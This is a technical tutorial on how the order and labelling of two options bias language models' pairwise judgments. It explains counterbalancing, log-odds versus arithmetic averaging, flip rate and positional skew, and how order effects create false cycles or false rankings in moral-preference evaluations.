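# Counterbalancing, permutation averaging and calibration for language models' pairwise judgments

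## How the order of two options enters a model's choice

A pairwise judgment is a choice that a language model makes between two options in a single prompt. Researchers collect many such judgments to grade other models' answers and, increasingly, to find out which of two wrongs a model treats as worse. The model's choice depends partly on which option comes first and which letter or number labels each one. Researchers usually use three procedures to remove this dependence. Counterbalancing shows each option equally often in each position. Permutation averaging combines the probabilities that an option receives under several orders. Calibration estimates the model's bias towards a position or label and subtracts it. Each procedure assumes something about how order affects the choice.

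How much order matters depends on the question. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on factual multiple-choice questions in English, order affected large models less than small ones and had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. But in *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six recent models play a two-player game, and when the payoffs gave them no reason to prefer either action, all six chose the first-listed one in at least 96% of replies, even though they reasoned first. Moral comparisons have no answer key and many are close, so they are probably more like Foster's game than like factual questions.

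### Reading a choice probability

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used a typical forced-choice prompt. It presents two one-sentence wrongs as Situation 1 and Situation 2, asks which is morally worse, and allows only a number in reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then draws one. Because the whole answer here fits into one token, the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the first step already contain the choice:

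p = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

This p is the choice probability, the probability that the model picks the first situation over the second. The division leaves out any probability on other tokens, which has little effect as long as the model keeps to the format. In Wasson and colleagues' data, the two digits together held on average 0.9999 of the probability for GPT-5.2 and 0.984 for Llama 4, the lowest of five models.

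The method needs access to token probabilities. Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide them, and ran the other models with reasoning switched off because they could not extract the probabilities after reasoning. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the first token can also be the start of a preliminary remark instead of the answer.

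The alternative is to ask the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the answers. Foster did this, as did Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which asked models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Counting works for any model and after any amount of reasoning, but it introduces sampling error. When the true probability is near one half, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way with 120 replies and about 4.5 with 480.

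### Scores, log-odds and the order effect

Probabilities are awkward to correct because they cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. A push that moves a choice from 0.50 to 0.73 cannot add the same 23 points to a choice that already stands at 0.95. Most corrections therefore work on log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of one half has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.80 has about 1.4, and a probability of 0.20 has about −1.4. The logistic function leads back from log-odds x to a probability:

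σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Adding 1 to the log-odds lifts 0.50 to 0.73, but 0.95 only to 0.98.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the model samples from it. For one-token answers, it divides the log-odds, so an option with probability 0.80 at temperature 1 has probability 0.94 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always gives the more likely answer, however narrow its lead, so a single answer shows only which option is more likely.

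The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons since 1952, gives every option a score. The log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. These differences are additive. If one option scores 0.4 above a second, and the second scores 0.4 above a third, the first must score 0.8 above the third. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used this property to predict each comparison in a triple from the other two, and measured inconsistency as the distance between the prediction and the answer.

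Nothing in the Bradley–Terry model refers to order. The simplest repair adds a constant:

log-odds of choosing the first option = score of the first − score of the second + b

The constant b is the order effect, which is positive when the model favours the first option and negative when it favours the second. With b = 1, a model picks the first of two equally bad options 73% of the time. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit this equation with a separate b for each judge model and trace the equation to Davidson and Beaver (1977). In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the order term and add terms for an answer's length and for whether it comes from the judge's own family of models.

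The equation assumes that b is the same for every pair, so being listed first has as large an effect when the model compares two killings as when it compares two discourtesies. This simplifying assumption may well be false. Even where it holds, b can be hard to see. If the score gap is 5, an order effect of 1 moves the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option only between 0.98 and 0.998, so the model appears unaffected by order. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) allows for this by dividing both the model's stance and the format's effect by a width, which measures how sharply the answers switch from one option to the other. In those terms, b is the format's effect divided by the width, so a small effect can produce the same b as a large one if the model's answers switch more sharply.

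### Position bias and label bias

Either position bias or label bias can produce b. Position bias is a preference for the first or second place in the prompt, regardless of which option is there. Label bias is a preference for an answer symbol such as A or 1, regardless of which option it labels. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both by swapping two answers without changing their wording. A model may still choose whichever answer is listed first or labelled "A".

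Let d be the log-odds that the label A adds. The log-odds of choosing the first option are the score gap plus b + d when that option is labelled A, and the gap plus b − d when the second option is labelled A. If the first option is always labelled A, only the sum b + d can be estimated, not the two biases separately. Foster separated them by using both assignments of letters to actions and both orders of the actions, which gives four versions of every question for each pair of letters. Both biases appeared when the models answered immediately. Gemma 4 leaned towards the first-listed action, while Qwen3.8 chose an action less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F.

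Whether an option's label or its position dominates seems to vary with the model and the task. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that removing the option letters markedly reduced the bias while shuffling them changed little, which suggests that the labels were the main cause. The position bias that remained was irregular. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a study of models that choose between images, Qwen kept favouring the first image after opaque two-character codes replaced the letters, so its preference was for the position.

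The distinction between a pull towards a slot and a pull towards its label matters more for explaining the bias than for removing it. If the labels stay with the slots, as "1" and "2" do in the prompt of Wasson and colleagues, swapping the options reverses which option each pull favours, so b can stand for their sum. Yes-or-no questions are harder because, as Huang points out, the slot, the answer word and the verdict all coincide in "do you approve?". Huang also found that several recent models lean towards the affirmative verdict itself. Balancing the order and the words does not reveal this lean, but it does not arise in a choice between two named wrongs, because neither option is an affirmative verdict.

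### Rankings and cycles

Here, a model treats one wrong as worse than another if it chooses the first more than half of the time. Its choices are transitive if, whenever it treats x as worse than y and y as worse than z, it also treats x as worse than z. A cycle violates this condition, as when the model treats A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) applies this majority-based condition, called weak stochastic transitivity, to language models. Stricter versions also constrain the sizes of the choice probabilities.

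A cycle matters because no ranking can represent it. A ranking gives each option a number for how wrong it is, with higher numbers for worse options. To fit the cycle, A's number would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, which would make A's number larger than itself. The Bradley–Terry model scores options in the same way, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes.

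The money pump is the classic illustration of the harm: an agent with cyclic preferences accepts a series of trades that each look like an improvement, and ends where it began with less money. Wasson and colleagues argue that in moral evaluation, if no ranking fits a model's choices, the model cannot have reached them by picking the worse violation each time, however apt the reasons it offers. A ranking that does fit does not prove that the model chose this way, since a process without any moral content can also produce one. The argument assumes that the recorded choices reflect the options, and an order effect violates that assumption.

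### A false cycle and a false ranking

Suppose a model scores three wrongs: 0.8 for wounding a bystander (A), 0.4 for betraying a friend (B) and 0 for desecrating a shrine (C). With no order effect, it would choose A over B and B over C with probability 0.60, and A over C with probability 0.69, so the ranking would be A, B, C. If b = 1 instead, the six possible prompts give the following results.

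| First option – second option | Score gap | Log-odds of the first, with b = 1 | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| B – C | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| C – A | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| C – B | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| B – A | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| A – C | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

The first option wins in every row because b exceeds the largest gap between the scores. An evaluator who shows A–B, B–C and C–A records 0.80, 0.80 and 0.55. If the evaluator reads these as preferences, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. These preferences form a cycle, even though the model's scores rank the three options consistently.

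A second evaluator shows C–B, B–A and C–A, and records 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55. These choices rank the shrine above the friend and the friend above the bystander, which is the exact reverse of the scores. Because the choices are transitive, a test for cycles would pass them. A false ranking is therefore more dangerous than a cycle, since it is harder to notice. If a study lists its options and always shows the earlier one first, a strong enough preference for the first slot will produce a ranking that matches the list. Wasson and colleagues found a similar effect. In one set of vignettes, Grok ranked physical harm first among seven kinds of violation, but ranked it second from last when they reversed the order within each pair.

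A smaller order effect does less damage but can still produce a cycle. At b = 0.5, the model picks A over C in either order, but order still decides the two closer pairs. If an evaluator shows B before A and C before B, the model picks B over A and C over B, which forms a cycle with its choice of A over C. Every pair comes out right in both orders only when b is below 0.4, the smallest gap.

### How many cycles to expect by chance

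If a model always picks the option shown first, and an evaluator randomizes the order within each pair, the model's choices among three options A, B and C form a cycle 25% of the time. The three pairs have eight equally likely layouts. The choices form a cycle only when each option is shown first exactly once, which happens in two layouts: A–B, B–C, C–A and B–A, C–B, A–C. In each of the other six, one option is shown first twice, another once and the third never, so the choices produce a ranking, and each of the six possible rankings occurs once. A model that flips a fair coin for every pair produces cycles at the same rate, because three coin flips also have eight equally likely outcomes.

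Real judges can come close to always choosing the first option. Liu and colleagues describe one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, that chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on pairs shown in both orders. The number of cycles expected from order alone grows with the number of options. The seven violations that Wasson and colleagues compared contain 35 triples. If the order within each pair were random, an always-first model would produce 8.75 cycles on average, and would produce none in only about 0.24% of layouts (5,040 possible rankings among 2,097,152 outcomes). If the order within every pair instead followed one fixed list, the same model would produce no cycles.

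A rate near 25% can also occur when content affects the choices. If the model in the example has no order effect and answers each pair once at temperature 1, it will still produce a cycle in about 22% of runs, because it chooses the higher-ranked of two neighbouring options only 60% of the time. Its choice probabilities would reveal the ranking, which random sampling can obscure in single answers.

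Position bias does not explain all cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu and colleagues found that when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, cycles were more frequent where swapping the order of the two options changed its preferences more. But some cycles remained on questions where it gave the same verdict in both orders for all three pairs.

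## Showing every pair in both orders and measuring the effect

Counterbalancing uses two prompts for every pair, identical except that the options are swapped. An evaluator comparing seven wrongs has 21 pairs, and so writes 42 prompts and sends each one in a new conversation. The evaluator then records which option each answer refers to, because "1" may mean wounding a bystander in one prompt and betraying a friend in the other. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that the order of scenarios also shifts human moral judgments, and they consider it unsettled whether language models are more sensitive than humans to such features of a question.

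### One order, a random order or both

Showing each pair in a single fixed order takes the fewest calls, one per pair, but the model's bias then favours the same option every time. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, always lists the better answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes randomized the positions when they used the collection for *Reliability without Validity* (2026). A fixed order also distorts comparisons between models. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, points out that a fixed order adds a constant offset that differs from model to model.

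Randomizing the order of each pair requires no extra model calls. It stops the bias from always helping the same option, so totals over many pairs, such as an option's overall win rate, are roughly fair. But each verdict is still subject to the full order effect, so a test for cycles can still find false cycles.

Showing both orders doubles the number of calls, but it is the only one of these designs that measures the order effect for each pair. With one call per pair, an evaluator can still estimate the average order effect by fitting it together with the options' scores. Chawla and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and also varied the wording and randomized the labels.

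### Separating the preference from the order effect

Let s be the model's preference for choosing A over B, in log-odds, and b the order effect. The log-odds of choosing A are then:

A shown first: ℓ₁ = s + b

A shown second: ℓ₂ = s − b

Both lines describe the choice of A, wherever A stands. With the log-odds aligned in this way, adding the lines cancels b and subtracting them cancels s:

s = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2

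b = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 2

Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.80 when A comes first and 0.35 when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.62. Half their sum, 0.38, is the model's preference for A, and half their difference, 1.00, is the order effect. The model leans slightly towards A and would choose it with probability 0.59 without the order effect. But the order effect is more than twice as large as the preference, so the model is more likely to choose B when B comes first.

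An evaluator who only ever shows A first cannot tell how much of the 1.39 comes from the order. The same number would result from a preference for A of 1.39 with no order effect (b = 0), a preference for A of 0.39 with b = 1, or a preference for B of 0.61 with b = 2. Further calls in the same order only measure the 1.39 more precisely.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *BayesJudge* for judges that may also declare a tie. Their bias parameter, β, enters the log-odds twice, so b = 2β. When they simulated judges with a known bias, the estimated bias stayed far from the true value with one order, while paired orders made the estimate more accurate and more certain. They also prove that if the prompt forbids ties, the answers cannot show how often the model would have called the two options equal. This matters for moral comparisons, because a choice probability of 0.60 may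 reflect a mild preference or a frequent tie that the model had to break somehow.

The two equations give each pair its own b, so the effect of order can differ between pairs. But they assume that coming first helps A as much as it helps B. Suppose instead that the model judges desecrating a shrine to be milder when it comes after a wounding, but judges the wounding to be equally bad in either position. Half of that shift would end up in the estimated preference and half in b. We cannot detect this error from two answers, because for any two numbers, some s and b will fit.

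### Crossing slot, label and question

An ordinary swap leaves any label bias mixed into b. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) had the same problem with four-option questions. Moving the correct answer through positions A to D showed that some models avoided D, but not whether they avoided the letter or the last position.

Foster's design shows each option in each position under each label, which separates the effect of position from the effect of the label. With numbers as labels, two of the four prompts list option 2 above option 1. Labels without a natural order make those prompts look less odd.

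A third factor is the polarity of the question, meaning whether the question is which option is morally worse or which is more acceptable. A model with a stable moral preference should reverse its choice when the question reverses. But some feature of an option, such as a vivid description, might lead the model to choose that option under both questions. Swapping the order does not remove this effect, because the option keeps the feature in either position.

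Let s now be the log-odds by which the model treats A as worse than B, v the pull towards naming A under either question, and d the log-odds that the label 1 adds. Two slots, two labels and two questions make eight conditions, with these log-odds of choosing A:

| Slot of A | Label of A | "Which is worse?" | "Which is more acceptable?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | s + v + b + d | −s + v + b + d |
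| First | 2 | s + v + b − d | −s + v + b − d |
| Second | 1 | s + v − b + d | −s + v − b + d |
| Second | 2 | s + v − b − d | −s + v − b − d |

The average of all eight cells is v. Half the difference between the averages of the two question columns is s. Half the difference between the average with A first and the average with A second is b, and half the difference between the averages for the two labels is d. An evaluator who asks only which option is worse can estimate s + v, but not s alone.

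The full design needs 168 prompts for 21 pairs. It also assumes that "more acceptable" is the exact opposite of "worse" and that b and d are the same under both questions. The eight cells can be used to check the second assumption, because each column gives its own b and d.

Testing order and labels separately can reveal instability that an ordinary swap, which changes both, hides. Zheng and colleagues tested a model they had trained to give the same verdict in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the model kept its verdict in 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but in 45.5% when only the order changed. On another set, PreferenceBench, it kept 87.2% of its verdicts when both changed, but 62.8% when only the labels changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. The training had used only the joint change, so the model had probably learned to handle that change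 in particular.

Some evaluators remove the labels' influence without measuring it. *ABCD* (2026) recommends giving every option the same kind of neutral label, having the model write out its chosen answer in full, and matching that text to the nearest option. With this method, evaluators can no longer simply read a choice probability from a single token.

### Recording answers and repeating prompts

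For every call, the evaluator should store the displayed order, the labels, the question, the raw answer and the option it refers to. A file with only the winning option doesn't show which slot the model favoured, and one with only the raw answer can make a biased model look consistent. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. Asked what kind of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini answered "A" under four different orders, while A stood for heat, electrical, solar and light in turn.

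Repeating the same prompt without swapping the order shows how much of the disagreement is sampling noise. Suppose a model has no order effect and chooses A with probability 0.60. If an evaluator asks it once in each order at temperature 1, the two answers will disagree 48% of the time. The evaluator should therefore compare the disagreement rate between swapped prompts with the rate between identical ones.

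In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35, verdicts from the two orders disagree 59% of the time. Verdicts from two runs of the same prompt disagree 32% of the time with A first and 45.5% with A second, or about 39% on average. The excess of 20 percentage points is due to order. In general, the excess equals the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.45².

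In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models each judged 29 closely matched answer pairs 50 times, with the order randomized between trials. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate, but it combines sampling noise with the effect of order, so it is not comparable with the flip rates below.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise, so *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) attributes every change in its deterministic runs to position. But hosted models are not perfectly deterministic, and Yagubyan still found some inconsistency at temperature 0, so a few repeats are worthwhile even at that setting.

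### Flip rate and positional skew

Two numbers summarize a set of counterbalanced answers. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the chosen option changes when the order changes. Ok and colleagues define the positional skew as the standard deviation, across positions, of each position's share of the answers to those flipping pairs. With two positions, this is the distance between the first position's share and one half. It is 0 if the answers are split equally between the positions and 0.5 if they all fall in the same one.

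Many studies report only how unevenly a model uses the two slots over all its answers. Ok and colleagues proved that, under balanced orders, this unevenness is exactly the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. For two options the proof is short. A pair that does not flip contributes one answer to each slot, since its chosen option stands first once and second once. Only flipping pairs can make the totals uneven. Let F be the flip rate and g the first slot's share of the answers to flipping pairs. The first slot's share of all answers is then:

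f = (1 − F) × ½ + F × g

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

f − ½ = F × (g − ½)

Ignoring the sign, the left side is the overall unevenness and the right side is flip rate times skew.

Suppose a model judges 100 pairs in both orders and flips on 20, choosing the first slot both times in 18 of them and the second slot both times in 2. Its flip rate is 0.20 and its skew is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Their product is 0.08, so the first slot receives 50% + 8% = 58% of the 200 answers. Another model flips on 80 pairs, 48 towards the first slot and 32 towards the second. Its skew is 0.10, but the product is still 0.08 and the first slot still receives 58%. The first slot's share therefore doesn't show that order decides four times as many of the second model's verdicts. Corrections can also change either the flip rate or the skew while barely changing the other, which is another reason to report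 both.

The identity holds only if every option appears equally often in each slot. If the better option stands first in 70% of prompts, a model with no bias will choose the first slot 70% of the time.

The flip rate depends on both b and the strength of the model's preferences. A model's more likely choice flips exactly when the order effect is larger in size than its preference, so the same b produces many flips in close pairs and few in lopsided ones. If b were the same for every pair, all these flips would favor the same slot, and the skew would be 0.5. If some flips favor each slot after repeats have ruled out noise, b varies from pair to pair.

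### How large the effect is now

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest recent audit, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers, at temperature 0 and with built-in reasoning suppressed. They measured position bias as how far the first answer's win rate was from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, this bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083.

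Qwen 3 8B was both the most biased judge and the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement with its own earlier verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. High agreement between identical prompts doesn't show whether a verdict would stay the same if the answers were swapped, because a model that always picked the first answer would also repeat itself perfectly.

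Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency and found a median flip rate of 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 0.077 to 0.253, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

The identity also limits position bias to half the flip rate, because the skew cannot exceed 0.5. For Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, that limit would be about 0.039, but the reported bias is 0.057. The excess could arise because the flip rate and the bias come from separate protocols, or because MT-Bench allows ties. The published bias values are therefore not pure measures of a preference between two slots.

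Zhang and colleagues estimated the order effect for three models that compared summaries of the same text. The table gives their β converted to b, and the number of pairs on which the answer changed with the order.

| Judge | b | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
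| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three estimates are negative, which indicates a preference for the second summary. With b = −4.70, a model choosing between two equally good summaries would pick the first less than 1% of the time. These values come from a statistical model fitted to verdicts at temperature 0, so their scale depends partly on that model's assumptions, and they are not directly comparable with a b computed from token probabilities. The counts are easier to interpret, and they are some evidence against describing DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position. If its flips were equally likely to favor either position, a split as uneven as 68 to 38 would occur only about once in 200 times.

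Position bias varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias was only 0.041 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, yet on the summaries it chose the second one in both orders for 794 pairs. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary here, but Yagubyan reports that it gave the first-presented answer the majority on 21 of 29 questions. The effect of position also varies with language. When Li and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to think step by step and moved the correct answer of multiple-choice questions between positions, its accuracy varied by 3.6 percentage points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

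*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an older study of 15 judges, had already found such reversals using three metrics. Repetition stability is the share of repeated identical prompts that receive the most common answer. Position consistency is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness runs from −1, when every pair flips towards the first slot, to 1, when every pair flips towards the second.

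Most of the capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, so random variation could not explain their flips. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfectly fair on MT-Bench, with a score of 0.01, but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, with a score of 0.22. On the same tasks, Claude 3 Haiku had a consistency of only 0.23 and a fairness score of 0.75, which implies that nearly all its flips went to the second slot. For two options, the raw fairness score is the number of flips towards the second slot minus the number towards the first. Like the overall share of answers, it depends on both how often a model flips and which slot it favours, so it is most informative when read alongside position consistency.

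Order affects judgments most when the two options are close. Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the gap in quality between two answers widened, although with many exceptions. Ok and colleagues found the same pattern in models' probabilities, across 41 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. When they compared a random question whose answer flipped with a random question whose answer stayed the same, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. A low flip rate on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge two similar wrongs consistently. An evaluator of moral preferences has to measure b on the actual pairs, because the close pairs are also the most likely to determine whether the preferences form a ranking or a cycle.

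## Averaging probabilities over orders and permutations

An evaluator who shows a model a pair in both orders gets two answers. Once both are expressed in terms of the same option, the evaluator can average them in two ways.

### Arithmetic and log-odds averaging

Let p₁ be the probability of choosing A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability of choosing A when A comes second. The simplest combination is the arithmetic mean:

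(p₁ + p₂) / 2

*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) uses this mean so that the probabilities of A over B and of B over A always add up to 1, which they may not do when each comes from a single order.

The alternative is to average the two log-odds, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, which gives the preference s described earlier, and convert the result back to a probability:

σ((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2) = √(p₁p₂) / (√(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)))

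The right-hand side is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options add up to 1.

The table shows both averages for the earlier example of three wrongs. The scores are 0.8 for wounding a bystander (A), 0.4 for betraying a friend (B) and 0 for desecrating a shrine (C), and the order effect is 1.

| Choice | Probability when listed first | Probability when listed second | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds mean |
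|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.802 | 0.354 | 0.578 | 0.599 |
| B over C | 0.802 | 0.354 | 0.578 | 0.599 |
| A over C | 0.858 | 0.450 | 0.654 | 0.690 |

Both averages recover the ranking A, B, C, whereas using a single order per pair had produced a cycle or reversed the ranking. The log-odds mean also recovers exactly the probabilities the model would give without an order effect, while the arithmetic means are closer to one half.

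### Why both averages pick the same winner

With two options and two orders, the arithmetic mean and the log-odds mean always favour the same option. The arithmetic mean favours A when p₁ + p₂ > 1, or equivalently when p₁ > 1 − p₂. Log-odds rise with probability, and the log-odds of 1 − p₂ are −ℓ₂. The condition is therefore equivalent to ℓ₁ > −ℓ₂, or ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ > 0, which is when the log-odds mean favours A. Cai and colleagues prove the same result for judges whose order effect is constant across pairs, but this argument holds for any two probabilities.

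Either average is adequate for determining which option the model treats as worse in each pair and whether those choices form a ranking. The choice of average matters when the strength of a preference is relevant, for example when comparing two models.

The proof does not extend to more than two probabilities per pair. An evaluator who also swaps the labels has four, and the two averages can then fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If the four probabilities that A is better are 0.999, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, their arithmetic mean is 0.475, so B is preferred. Averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.74, so A is preferred, because the one near-certain judgment outweighs the other three.

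Log-odds averaging also needs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. It fails when the evaluator estimates a probability from a single answer, or from repeated answers that all agree, unless they adjust the counts, for instance by adding half an answer to each option. The arithmetic mean needs no adjustment, but with one answer per order it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

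The two averages also measure different things. The arithmetic mean is the probability that the model picks A if the pair appears in random order, which is useful for predicting behaviour. The log-odds mean estimates how likely the model would be to pick A if order had no effect, which is closer to what an evaluator of moral preferences wants to know.

### How arithmetic averaging weakens preferences

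Liu and colleagues calculated how much strength the arithmetic mean loses. Let D be the net first-slot preference, the probability of picking the first of two equally good options minus the probability of picking the second. For such a pair, the model picks the first option with probability P = (1 + D)/2.

Now suppose A becomes slightly better than B. On the logistic curve, a probability P rises at the rate P(1 − P) per unit of score gap. When A comes first, this rate is:

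P(1 − P) = (1 − D²) / 4

When A comes second, its probability is 1 − P, which gives the same rate, so the average of the two orders also rises at (1 − D²)/4. Without an order effect, P would be one half and the rate would be 1/4, so the order effect multiplies the slope of the average by 1 − D². The slope falls because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1, and a strong order effect pushes the two probabilities towards those ends.

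A judge that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and keeps 1 − 0.64 = 36% of its sensitivity to small differences. If it scores A 0.4 higher than B, its arithmetic mean probability of choosing A is 0.536. A model with the same scores and no order effect would choose A with probability 0.599. A reader comparing the two averages might conclude that the first model gives less weight to the difference between the two wrongs, when only its order effect is larger.

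Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on 18 judges that had compared answers to 990 questions. They used 594 of the questions to estimate each judge's order effect and the quality of the models that wrote the answers. On 198 other questions, they measured each judge's sensitivity to quality with and without a term for the order effect. For the 15 judges with usable results, the ratio between the two measurements closely matched 1 − D². The logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 3% higher than predicted.

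They then averaged the verdicts from matched orders and measured sensitivity again. Llama-4-Scout stayed at 54% of its order-adjusted sensitivity and gemma-3n-E4B at 71%. Most judges lost much less, and the median judge retained 93%. The 15 judges do not include the DeepSeek judge that almost always chose the first answer. Its estimated sensitivity was zero even after Liu and colleagues had adjusted for order, so there was no preference for averaging to recover.

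Stronger preferences lose a smaller share of their strength. If p is the log-odds mean and u = 2p − 1 is the winner's lead, with a minus sign when B wins, a formula from Cai and colleagues gives the arithmetic mean exactly:

arithmetic mean − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 − D²) / (1 − u²D²)

The factor is 1 − D² when u is near 0 and approaches 1 as u approaches 1 or −1. Because the loss depends on the gap, arithmetic means generally do not fit the Bradley–Terry model even when the model's scores do. The misfit is negligible in the example with b = 1. With b = 3 and score gaps of 1, 1 and 2, the averaged log-odds for the two smaller gaps add up to 0.41, but the averaged log-odds for the larger gap are 0.54. A test that predicts the third comparison from the other two would find an inconsistency caused by the averaging.

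The distortion can be worse if the order effect varies between pairs. Suppose A exceeds B by 0.4 and B exceeds C by 0.4, with no order effect in either pair. The arithmetic and log-odds means are then both 0.599 for each pair. If A–C has a gap of 0.8 but an order effect of 2, its arithmetic mean is only 0.587. The model still seems to rank A, B, C, but it appears to violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The log-odds mean for A–C is 0.690, which removes the violation.

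### What log-odds averaging assumes

Log-odds averaging removes any order effect that helps both options of a pair equally, even if its size differs from pair to pair. It does not remove a bias that shifts how the model compares the options. Half of that shift remains in the estimated preference, which can be enough to change the winner.

Suppose a model leans slightly towards the desecration as the worse act, with log-odds of −0.2 for choosing the wounding, but judges the desecration to be milder when it has just read about the wounding. If reading about the wounding first raises the log-odds by 0.6, they are 0.4 when the wounding comes first and −0.2 when it comes second. Their mean is 0.1, so both averages pick the wounding.

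*BayesBench* (2026) proves that the arithmetic mean is exact when the bias instead shifts the probability itself by a fixed amount, so that p₁ = q + δ and p₂ = q − δ for some true probability q. In that case the log-odds mean would overstate the preference. But a fixed shift in probability cannot hold for strong preferences, because it would push some probabilities above 1, so a fixed shift in log-odds is the more plausible approximation. Evaluators can check this on their own data by comparing pairs with weak and strong preferences. The log-odds assumption fits if the difference in log-odds between the two orders is about the same for both kinds of pair, and the *BayesBench* assumption fits better if the difference in probability is.

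### When the average is near one half

An average of one half can mean indifference or two confident answers that contradict each other. A model that chooses A with probability 0.52 when A comes first and 0.48 when A comes second has an average of 0.50. So does a model with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Averaging the log-odds also gives 0.50 in both cases.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), which fitted numerical utilities to models' choices, argues that this ambiguity is harmless because a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference when the prompt forces it to choose. Its evidence is that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit the choices much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had real preferences and a separate order effect. In the example of three wrongs, with b = 1 and temperature 0, the model picks the first option in all six prompts,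 so all three averages are exactly one half even though its scores rank the wrongs.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude Opus model made eight choices of taste, such as between two names for a café, and the results split almost evenly. Without a separate measure of how often the model picked each position, the result could not show whether the model was indifferent or had a fixed preference for one position.

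Evaluators can distinguish random variation from order effects by repeating each prompt. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, combined six wordings with both orders and ran each version four times. For Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS, random variation between identical calls accounted for 76% and 88% of all disagreement. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest source of disagreement.

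The distinction also affects majority votes. Suppose an evaluator collects four answers, two in each order, from a model that chooses A with probability 0.98 when A comes first and 0.10 when it comes second. The average probability is 0.54, but the votes split two against two 78% of the time. If the probability were 0.54 in both orders, they would split evenly only 37% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that lowering the temperature produced more such ties in Qwen. Their estimate of temperature's effect on accuracy shifted by almost 10 percentage points depending on whether they counted ties as abstentions or as coin flips.

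### Sets of orders for more than two options

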